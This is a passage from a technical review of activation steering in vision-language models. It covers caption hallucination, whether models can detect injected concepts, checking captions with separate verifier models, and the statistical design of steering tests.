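The choice of training image matters a great deal. In a separate comparison, vectors trained on randomly chosen examples reduced CHAIR per caption to 24.6% on average, slightly better than the 25.8% for vectors trained on the researchers' chosen examples. But their recall was lower, at 67.4% compared with 77.6%. One possible reason is that bad descriptions are often longer, so a vector trained to avoid them may make the model write less.

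On Qwen2-VL-7B, the vector hardly changed the captions. The average of the two CHAIR scores fell from 14.9% to 13.3%, and recall stayed at about 68.5%.

The best layers for this vector differ from those for Revis. In LLaVA-1.5, strong steering reduced false mentions most in layers 1 to 5 and increased them in layers 10 to 22. The success in early layers is unsurprising because the vector is applied at the image tokens.

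### Vectors made from text

Researchers can also build accuracy vectors without images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took its vectors from the text-only language models on which the VLMs are based. To make a counting vector, for example, the researchers averaged the activations of number-related words in a set of sentences and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences.

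These vectors represent a kind of information, such as "mention a colour", without specifying its content. A counting vector might make the model focus on number without making "two" more likely than "three".

With steering, accuracy on spatial questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, rose from 76.0% to 83.3% for PaliGemma2-3B and from 73.3% to 80.7% for Idefics3-8B. For counting, the largest improvement was from 59.3% to 62.7%. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, so each task probably had 150 questions, which would make the largest gain about 11 questions.

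These results don't show that captions become more accurate. A question such as "Is the lamp left of the bed?" names the objects to consider, but a model writing a caption has to choose them itself. A vector for spatial relations might correct the positions in a caption, or it might make the model describe more positions and get some of them wrong.

Text vectors can also make a model less accurate. In the same work, Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector from its text model to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow to orange and then to red.

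In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, steering the image tokens with text directions never made the model report the concept. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the red vector was only used to shift a colour similar to red, and the models were different.

### Fewer errors or fewer words?

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues raised a general objection to these methods. They argue that a steering direction contains two parts:

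d = Δ_hallucination + Δ_other

The first part changes how much the model hallucinates, while the second changes other aspects of its writing, such as length and word choice. Masking an image or adding noise to it changes both parts, so adding d does too. This entanglement differs from the one Revis addresses, because a vector could be perpendicular to the language prior and still make captions shorter.

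For VTI, the researchers traced the effect to the marker that ends a caption. They had the model process a fixed text and measured, at each step t, how far the best other token was ahead of the end marker:

margin_t = max z_t(other token) − z_t(end marker)

Here z_t is a token's logit. If the model always picks the most probable token, it stops when the margin becomes negative. Suppose the margin after the third sentence is 0.5, so the model goes on to a fourth. If steering lowers the margin by 1, the caption ends after the third sentence and omits any objects, true or false, that the fourth would have mentioned. VTI lowered the margin at every stage of the text.

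Stopping early is a very effective way to reduce CHAIR. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three limits on length, and the table gives CHAIR per caption followed by CHAIR per object:

| Token limit | Unsteered | VTI | Revis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14% / 6.4% | 9% / 3.9% | 7% / 3.4% |
| 128 | 28% / 8.2% | 24% / 6.4% | 20% / 7.4% |
| 512 | 31% / 8.1% | 35% / 7.5% | 25% / 8.2% |

Without steering, lowering the length limit from 512 to 64 tokens reduced the share of captions with a false object from 31% to 14%. No steering method reduced it as much at 512 tokens. A steered model should therefore be compared with an unsteered one whose captions are equally short.

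The 64-token row comes close to such a comparison. If most detailed descriptions reach the limit, the captions in that row are about equally long, yet both methods reduced false mentions. So early stopping can't explain the whole effect in this model. But Revis made almost no difference at 64 tokens in two other models, Qwen3-VL-8B (8% with and without it) and Qwen2.5-VL-32B (9% without it, 8% with it).

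Recall is another way to test the objection. Zhang and colleagues report recall and average caption length for LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 photographs. They also tested Nullu, which removes a "hallucination" subspace from the model, and their own method, MESA.

| Method | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
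| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of what each method removes. For every 100 objects in the photographs, a model with a recall of R percent names R true objects. If a fraction c of the objects it names are false (its CHAIR per object), it also names about Rc/(1 − c) false ones, assuming both measures count each object once. The unsteered model therefore names about 77.7 true objects and 12.0 false ones.

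- VTI loses 2.6 true objects and removes 1.8 false ones.
- Nullu loses 2.6 true objects and removes 0.8 false ones.
- MESA loses 1.9 true objects and removes 4.9 false ones.

Deleting objects at random would remove about 6.5 true objects for every false one. All three methods are more selective than that, but VTI still removes more true objects than false ones. VTI did much better in Qwen-VL, where it shortened captions by 15% but lowered recall by only 0.4 points, and CHAIR per object fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. The missing text seems to have contained few true objects that the rest of the caption didn't mention.

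Retraining can involve the same trade-off between recall and false mentions as steering. RLAIF-V, a retraining method that Shi and colleagues also tested, had the lowest CHAIR per caption in their comparison, at 18.1%, but its recall was only 59.2%.

Nullu keeps captions about the same length but gives them more rare words and fewer common ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes hallucination more likely. A rare word may be more accurate than a common one, as with "dachshund" instead of "dog". But CHAIR doesn't count lecterns, so replacing a false "chair" with a false "lectern" would improve the score without making the caption more accurate.

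MESA tries to find a direction that affects only hallucination. It first trains a small network to alter the image tokens slightly, with two goals:

L = Σₖ wₖ KL(P ‖ Pₖ) + KL(P ‖ P_original)

P is the model's prediction for the next token when its image tokens are altered, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term moves P toward the predictions Pₖ, weighted by wₖ, that the model makes when the image is noisy, masked, blurred, scrambled or missing. The second term keeps P close to the prediction for the original image, except on the most probable tokens, where the researchers expect hallucinations to arise. The steering direction is the main difference between the model's activations with the original image tokens and its activations with the altered ones.

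Variants of MESA show that captions can have fewer errors without being shorter. When the researchers trained with only the first term, LLaVA-1.5's captions became 6% longer and recall rose from 77.7% to 79.3%, while CHAIR per object fell from 13.4% to 12.2%. The full method reduced false mentions much more but lost this gain in recall.

MESA doesn't fully preserve the model's way of writing either. Its training compares predictions only for the first token of an answer, so it doesn't directly control when a caption ends. MESA shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 5% when the model always picked the most probable token, and by 9–10% when the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many applications do. With random sampling, recall also fell by 0.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the sampling method.

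## Can the model itself tell that a concept was added?

If a steered model could distinguish an added concept from the contents of the photograph, it could check its own captions, for example by warning that the pizza came from the steering vector. Some models can identify an added concept in favourable conditions, but they can almost never do so in conditions that resemble captioning.

### The injected-thought test

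The original experiments, which Anthropic announced in October 2025, used text models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added a concept vector in some of the trials. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injections in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

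One of the failures resembles what happens in a steered caption, because the vector changed the text without the model reporting that anything had been added. With a vector for "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues adapted the test to VLMs. In the prompt, they tell the model that researchers inject thoughts in only some trials, and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields: the main object it sees, whether a thought was injected, and what the thought was. If the researchers inject "pizza" while showing a zebra, the right answers are "zebra", "yes" and "pizza". A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection, names the right concept as the thought, and doesn't also report seeing that concept.

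The main test used a uniform gray image and added text directions at the answer positions. The table compares six VLMs, each at its own best layer and strength. The last column comes from a control in which the researchers added the same vectors but asked the model only for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts.

| Model | Reported an injection (concept vector) | Reported an injection (random vector) | Named the concept as a thought | Named it as the first word |
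|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | no valid answers |

Only Gemma-3-27B, when asked about injected thoughts, named the concept more often than steering alone would explain. It reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials without one (0.3%), and the vectors never made it answer yes to unrelated factual questions whose correct answer was no.

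The paper's headline comparison for Gemma is 35% against 3%, but the first figure is based on MiniLM scoring, which is more lenient, and the second on exact matching. With MiniLM scoring for both, the rates are 35% and 15%, so the difference is smaller but still there.

Qwen3-VL-8B often detected an injection without identifying the concept. It reported an injection in 61% of trials but named the right concept in only 3%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar result for large open text models. They could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts.

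### What happens when there is something to see

A gray image is the easiest case, because nothing in it competes with the added concept. When the researchers showed Gemma an image of an unrelated object instead, it named the added concept as a thought in 2.7% of trials, down from 34.7%, and reported any injection in 15.3%, down from 44.7%. Real photographs also lowered the success rate, from 41.7% to 1.9% for the 36 concepts that match COCO categories.

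To find out where in the model the image interferes, the researchers used the replacement experiment described earlier, in which the gray image's tokens replace the real image's tokens from a chosen layer onward.

| First layer with gray image tokens | Named the added concept as a thought |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32.7% |
| 15 | 33.3% |
| 25 or later | 0.7–2.7% |

The interfering information must therefore reach the text positions somewhere between layers 15 and 25. The researchers tested no layers in between, so the experiment can't narrow the range further.

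The concept was added at layer 37, well after this interference. By then the image has already changed the state of the text positions, so it can suppress the report without competing with the concept at that layer. This is a problem for using the test on captions, where there is always an image.

The effect of showing an object varies by layer and model. When the researchers steered Gemma at layer 33, an object in view hardly affected how often it reported an injection, and it named both the object and the added concept correctly in 9% of trials. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, showing an object raised the success rate from 6.7% to 16.0%, but this model also reported injections in 28 of 151 trials where no concept had been injected.

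### The most harmful additions go unreported

The test does worst at the image tokens, where steering changes captions most. When the researchers added visual directions there at layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept in 47–49% of trials but reported an injection in only 0–2%. The same kind of steering put absent objects into 87% of captions. Adding concept vectors inside the visual encoder also made the model report absent objects, but it never reported an injection.

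Strong random vectors at the image tokens, by contrast, often led Gemma to report an injection. A self-check based on this test would therefore sometimes warn about random noise but almost never about a convincing injected concept such as pizza.

Changing the strength of additions at the answer positions doesn't solve the problem. Gemma usually failed to detect them at a relative strength of 0.1, and stronger additions made it more likely to report seeing the concept.

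Text models seem better at separating added concepts from their input. Lindsey added a concept vector at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, so an added concept doesn't have to overwrite what the model reads. But a visual direction added at the image tokens may be too similar to real visual information for Gemma to tell them apart.

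### Small changes to the question change the answer

Gemma's reports also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers added the same vectors at layer 37 with the gray image and changed only the instructions:

| Prompt | Named as a thought | Reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Also states that most trials have no injection | 20.7% | 24.7% |
| Doesn't state that thoughts are separate from the image | 10.0% | 65% |
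| Asks about the injection before the image | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Lindsey's introduction, adapted to images | 0.0% | 52.0% |

A "no" from the model therefore doesn't show that it lacks information about the concept. The researchers tested this by computing another direction, from activations that led toward "no" to those that led toward "yes", and adding it at layer 45. With the prompt that asks about the injection first, the model then named the right concept in 38.7% of trials, so it had the information. With Lindsey's introduction, "yes" answers rose to 39%, but the model named the concept as a thought in only 2.7% of trials and still often reported seeing it.

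Other wordings cause false alarms. With one paraphrase, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the concept images even though the researchers had added nothing. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

Training might make such reports more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned text models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts absent from their training, without false alarms. But even a perfect detector would show only that someone had steered the model, and a steered caption may still be true, as when a model steered toward "pizza" describes a photograph of a pizzeria.

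### Asking about the picture instead

A direct question about the image seems a better check than a question about injected thoughts. The caption experiment showed that steering changes yes/no answers much less than it changes captions. The steered model answered yes for at most 19% of the photographs. Even if all of those photographs had false captions, the model would still have answered no about the object for at least 78% of the false captions (68 of every 87).

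Another of the researchers' tests supports the same conclusion. They showed Gemma an image, filled in its answer to a question about the main object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. Gemma rejected an unrelated word in 99% of trials. Adding the word's concept beforehand made Gemma accept the word in at most 1.3% of trials. Lindsey, by contrast, had found that a similar addition could make text models accept a word they would otherwise reject. Gemma probably compared the word with the image instead of relying on what it had "intended".

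These results don't establish that a steered model can reliably correct a finished caption. The researchers asked their yes/no questions separately from the captioning, whereas a model checking a caption in which it wrote "pizza" also has that word in its input. One also can't expect the model to correct itself as it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested five text models with steering unrelated to the task. Only the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, often interrupted itself with phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. A plausible false object in a caption would probably be harder to notice than a sudden change of topic.

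### Checking with steering switched off

It is safer to check the caption with steering switched off, or with another model. A fresh run without the vector processes the original image, so the vector can't directly cause mistakes in the check. This argument is based on how steering works, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not test an unsteered model as a verifier.

The verifier should process the image again from the start, because models usually store the results of their first pass over a prompt and reuse them for later answers. If someone steers the image tokens, turns steering off and then asks a follow-up question in the same conversation, the model may still use the altered tokens. The verifier should also answer questions about individual objects without seeing the caption, which might influence its answers.

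The yes/no results give a rough idea of how well this could work. Without steering, Gemma answered yes for only 7% of the absent objects. By the same calculation, it would have rejected the object for at least 80 of every 87 false captions (92%), compared with at least 78% for the steered model. The unsteered model also confirmed nearly all the objects that were present, but these were the large main subjects of their photographs. It would probably reject small or partly hidden objects more often.

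An unsteered copy is much less useful against errors that the model also makes without steering. In *NoLan* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's visual encoder alone correctly identified whether an object was present in 83% of the cases where the full model had hallucinated. This suggests that many of the errors come from the language model's priors about what a scene contains, which remain when steering is off.

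The best evidence on repeated errors comes from a different task. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to click on a target in a screenshot and checked whether a second answer disagreed with the first. When the first click was wrong, the same model repeated the error in 64–83% of cases. A different model caught more of the errors:

| First model | Errors caught by the same model | Errors caught by a different model |
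|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% |

The different model has this advantage partly because it disagrees more often, including when the first answer was right. For GPT-6.1, the different model flagged 14% of all clicks, and the same model flagged 4%. When both checks were adjusted to flag about 7% of clicks, the different model caught 9 of 23 errors and the same model caught 6. Using a different model still helped, but much less than in the table.

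Different VLMs also share errors about objects. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a huge collection of web images for those that made one VLM report an absent object, then tried them on other VLMs. On average, the other models made the same error on 11% to 60% of the images, depending on the model. The error rate varied with both the image encoder and the language model. With the same language model, a version with a CLIP encoder made the error on 60% of the images and one with SigLIP on 43%, though the SigLIP version also missed more objects that were present. When only the language model changed, the rate on one set of images was 49% with Vicuna and 26% with Llama.

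Ideally, a verifier should therefore have a different encoder and a different language model from the captioner. Even that doesn't make its errors independent of the captioner's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced hallucinations to a similar internal organisation in five VLMs with different designs, which is another reason to expect some shared errors.

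A verifier can also fail because the task is hard. Even strong closed models struggled in *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), which tested whether models could detect a mismatch between a caption and an image, explain it and locate the visual evidence.

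## How should a test of steered captions be designed?

Suppose a researcher has a steering direction for pizza and wants a VLM to mention pizza more often when the image contains it. A good test would show how many of the new mentions are correct, what else changed in the captions, and whether a simpler method would have worked as well. The steps below use this example with invented numbers.

### Collect images with and without the target

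Half of the images should contain a pizza and half should not, so that the test can distinguish justified emphasis from false mentions. Two vectors could each produce 100 captions that mention pizza, out of 200, but differ in accuracy. With the first vector, 90 of those mentions might be true and 10 false. With the second, 50 might be true and 50 false, so a mention is no evidence that the image contains a pizza.

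Many of the pizzas should be small or off to one side, so that the unsteered model misses some of them. Steering can't add a true mention if the model already names the pizza. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about text models, that a test should measure whether steering changes the samples that don't already show the target behaviour. The images without pizza should include restaurant tables as well as savannahs, since a vector may cause more false mentions where a pizza would be plausible. Someone should also check every image for pizza, because the labels in collections such as COCO are incomplete.

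An even better test uses edited pairs, such as a photograph of a pizza on a table and a copy with the pizza edited out. The researcher can count a pair as correct only if the model mentions the pizza when captioning the original and not when captioning the copy.

A strict count of this kind can reveal a problem that is not visible in separate averages. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on images that contradict common knowledge, such as a watermelon with a red rind. It asked each question twice, telling the model once to rely on the image and once to ignore it. On average, the models preferred the right answer 45.7% of the time when told to use the image and 68.9% when told to ignore it. If the two results were independent, both answers would be right for about 31% of the examples, but the actual figure was 14.7%. The models often favoured the same source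 whichever instruction they received.

### Compare steering with four alternatives

Each comparison rules out a different explanation for a change in the captions.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have written the same thing anyway |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| The direction of an unrelated concept, such as "violin" | Any direction that represents an object has the same effect |
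| A written request for the same change | A prompt would have worked just as well |

The researcher should run all four on the same images and score each caption in full, since counting only pizzas would miss other false objects.

The cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the activation. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, d is 2,560 and the cosine is about 0.02, so random directions are nearly orthogonal to the pizza direction and to the direction for any other particular concept.

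Steering in a random direction can change what a model writes. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of a text model, one random direction lowered the main outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. Researchers should therefore use several random directions and report how much their effects vary. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five and kept each fixed across all examples.

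Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by different amounts, because models are more sensitive to some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed a text model's next-word probabilities by the same amount on unrelated prompts. Even then, none of 320 random directions had as large an average effect on the target behaviour as the real vector. For captions, the researcher could match the disruption on a separate set of ordinary photographs.

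Researchers can also build a stricter control from their own image pairs by randomly swapping which image counts as "with pizza" before averaging the differences, but this doesn't reliably remove the concept. When Luo and colleagues did the equivalent with text, a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine of more than 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. A real vector whose effect is no larger than this control's may therefore still be specific to its concept.

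The test needs a vector for an unrelated concept because a structured vector can have effects that a random one lacks. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two text models toward simple language tasks. Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same size. If a violin vector adds as many pizzas to captions as the pizza vector, the pizza vector's meaning can't explain the added pizzas.

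The written request should state what the researcher wants, for example "Describe the image and mention any pizza you can see." The researcher should try several wordings, so that the request gets as much tuning as the vector. Steering can work better than a written request. In the test by Li, Li and colleagues, a learned direction with no written instruction raised the share of examples with both answers right from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction used in the same way lowered it to 5.9%, another sign that random steering isn't neutral. But for an ordinary request such as mentioning pizza, a prompt may well be enough.

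### Choose the layer and strength on other images

The researcher needs three separate sets of images: one for computing the vector, one for choosing the settings and one for the final results. The final set has to be separate because the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck. If 35 settings all had a true success rate of 33% and the researcher tried each on 50 independent examples, the best one would score about 47% by chance alone.

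Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues followed this rule in their injected-thought test. They tried seven layers and five strengths on 50 concepts, and the best setting succeeded 38% of the time. On 100 new concepts, that setting succeeded 33% of the time. With samples this small, the drop could be due to chance, but 33% is the better estimate of the setting's success rate.

The rule for choosing the setting should also limit side effects. For example, the researcher could consider only strengths that raise each kind of error by at most two percentage points, then choose the one with the most true mentions. Zero should be an option, in case no strength is worth using. The researcher must then keep the setting fixed, even if the final results are disappointing.

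*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested such a rule on four text models and seven behaviours. The average gain in the intended behaviour was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as in the selection data (0.125). With damage limited to one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, 23 of 24 settings kept their intended effect on new questions, but only nine also stayed within the limit. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect sampling uncertainty rather than real damage. In either case, finding a safe strength may require a larger selection set than finding an effective one.

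Steering settings should be selected using captions rather than yes/no answers. Raj selected settings using two-way choices. When the models then wrote freely, steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

### Score four things

For each strength and each comparison, the researcher should report four numbers:

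- **True mentions:** the share of images with a pizza whose captions say there is one.
- **False mentions:** the share of images without a pizza whose captions say there is one.
- **Other false claims:** the share of captions with at least one false claim about anything else.
- **True content lost:** the share of true claims in the unsteered captions that the steered captions leave out.

Combining these measures into one score would let a gain in one hide a loss in another. It would also fix the weight given to inventing a pizza relative to omitting a dog, although the right weight depends on who is using the captions.

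The scoring rules should be set before scoring starts. If a caption mentions a pizza that isn't in the image, details such as its olives should count as part of the same false claim, not as additional ones. The scorers should see the captions in random order, without knowing which came from a steered model.

The third score should cover every claim in a caption, not just a list of common objects, because limiting the loss on one measure doesn't prevent losses on things it leaves out. In Raj's tests, settings chosen to lose no more than three points on the three benchmarks lost an average of ten points on mathematical word problems, which weren't among those benchmarks. Most of the individual losses were too uncertain to confirm, but the average is large enough to be a concern.

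### Show the results at every strength

Suppose the researcher tests 100 images with a pizza and 100 without, and gets these results.

| Strength (α) | All captions that mention pizza | True mentions | False mentions | Captions with other false claims | True content lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 55% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 72% | 2% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 87% | 5% | 12% | 6% |
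| 0.4 | 79% | 97% | 61% | 45% | 38% |

The share of captions that mention pizza rises at every step, but most of the damage appears only at α = 0.4. Someone who looks only at the second column would choose 0.4 and report that steering nearly triples the number of mentions, while someone who scores all the errors but tests only 0.4 would conclude that steering ruins captions. At 0.2, the same vector looks successful, adding 32 true mentions and four false ones.

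In the table, errors increase sharply somewhere between settings of 0.2 and 0.4, so the researcher should test 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35 before recommending a setting near the point where the increase begins.

Even the result at 0.2 depends on how common pizzas are. Suppose the model captions 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a pizza. At the rates in the table, steering at 0.2 would produce about 44 true mentions and 48 false ones, so more than half of its mentions would be false. Without steering, there would be about 28 true mentions and 10 false ones. Testing equal numbers of images with and without the target is a good way to measure both rates, but the researcher should then apply those rates to the mix of images that users will have.

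To compare two layers or two methods, it helps to plot true mentions against false mentions, with one point for each steering strength α. The better one has more true mentions at the same rate of false ones. This avoids comparing them at the same α, which can have very different effects in different layers.

The strength axis should also mark the size of the natural change, which is the average difference a real pizza makes to the activation. In tests by Shih and colleagues, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and vectors of natural size did little. A vector that works only at such sizes may still be useful, but its success isn't good evidence that the model normally represents the concept that way.

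### Work out the uncertainty

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. In the caption test by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, none of the 108 unsteered captions named the absent concept. If the true rate is p and the captions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁸. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/108) ≈ 2.7%

Any higher rate would produce zero mentions less than 5% of the time, so 2.7% is a one-sided 95% upper bound.

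With steering at the image tokens, 94 of the 108 captions named the concept. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a rate is near 0 or 100%, is

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, 94/108 = 0.870, n is 108, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.888 ± 0.066)/1.036, or about 79% to 92%.

Both calculations assume that the photographs are independent, but the 108 photographs consist of three from each of 36 object categories. If photographs in the same category always gave the same result, there would in effect be only 36 observations, so the upper bound would rise to 8% and the interval would widen to about 72–94%. The true uncertainty is probably between these two extremes. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole categories instead of single photographs when estimating the uncertainty,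 or avoid the problem by using more categories and fewer photographs of each.

Measuring a small side effect takes a larger sample than measuring the main effect. In the invented table, five false mentions in 100 captions are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researcher would need 299 independent captions with no false mentions.

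### Compare captions of the same image

The steered and unsteered captions should describe the same photographs. Some photographs are hard to describe with or without steering, so if each set of captions came from different photographs, the difference in accuracy would partly reflect which photographs were harder. Comparing the two captions of each photograph also makes the estimate of steering's effect more precise.

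Suppose 40 of 200 unsteered captions contain a false claim, compared with 56 of 200 steered captions, an increase of eight percentage points. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 16 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

Now suppose the researcher compares the two captions for each photograph and finds that steering introduced errors into 20 accurate captions and corrected 4 inaccurate ones. The other 176 stayed accurate or stayed inaccurate. The share of inaccurate captions still rises by eight points, since (20 − 4)/200 = 8%, but the confidence interval is now about 3 to 13 points. If the captions that changed were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

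The same totals could come from steering that made 56 accurate captions inaccurate and corrected 40 others. The average would not show that the vector had changed the accuracy of almost half the captions. The researcher should therefore report both counts, not just the difference.

### Look for images where steering fails

Two steering vectors can have the same average effect but fail in different ways. Suppose each removes 20% of the true content from a set of captions. The first drops one of the five facts in every caption, while the second leaves four out of five captions intact and turns the rest into nonsense. Slightly reducing the steering strength might fix the first problem, but to fix the second, the researcher has to find out which images cause it.

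The best evidence on uneven effects comes from a text model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For each question, it measured

Δ = (steered lead of the target answer) − (unsteered lead of the target answer)

where the "lead" is the target answer's logit minus that of the other answer. Steering usually worked on average, but for some questions Δ was negative, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the target. The share of such questions varied between behaviours, so the work reports it alongside the average effect. A test of captions could likewise report the share of images for which each kind of error increased.

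More training examples probably wouldn't solve the problem. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours where the difference between the two activations pointed in a similar direction for every pair. The work suggests that the unreliable behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, so the average vector represents many of the examples badly.

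A researcher with pairs of pizza images can check this before generating any captions by computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the average vector. The length of the difference is a less certain guide. In Llama 2, more steerable behaviours tended to have larger differences, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and steering success across 50 behaviours.

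It isn't known whether agreement between pairs also predicts which vectors work reliably for captions. The Llama 2 experiments used no images and scored a choice between two short answers, whereas a caption contains many words that steering can change.

The injected-thought test, which did not measure captions, provides some evidence that steering has uneven effects in a VLM. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran the test five times for each of 150 concepts, randomly sampling Gemma-3-27B's words according to their probabilities. The model succeeded in 32% of trials. If every concept had the same 32% chance, about 128 of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 70 did. Steering must therefore have worked repeatedly for some concepts and rarely or never for others. Generating several captions per image would let a researcher make the same check and distinguish images on which a vector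 consistently fails from those on which it failed once by chance.
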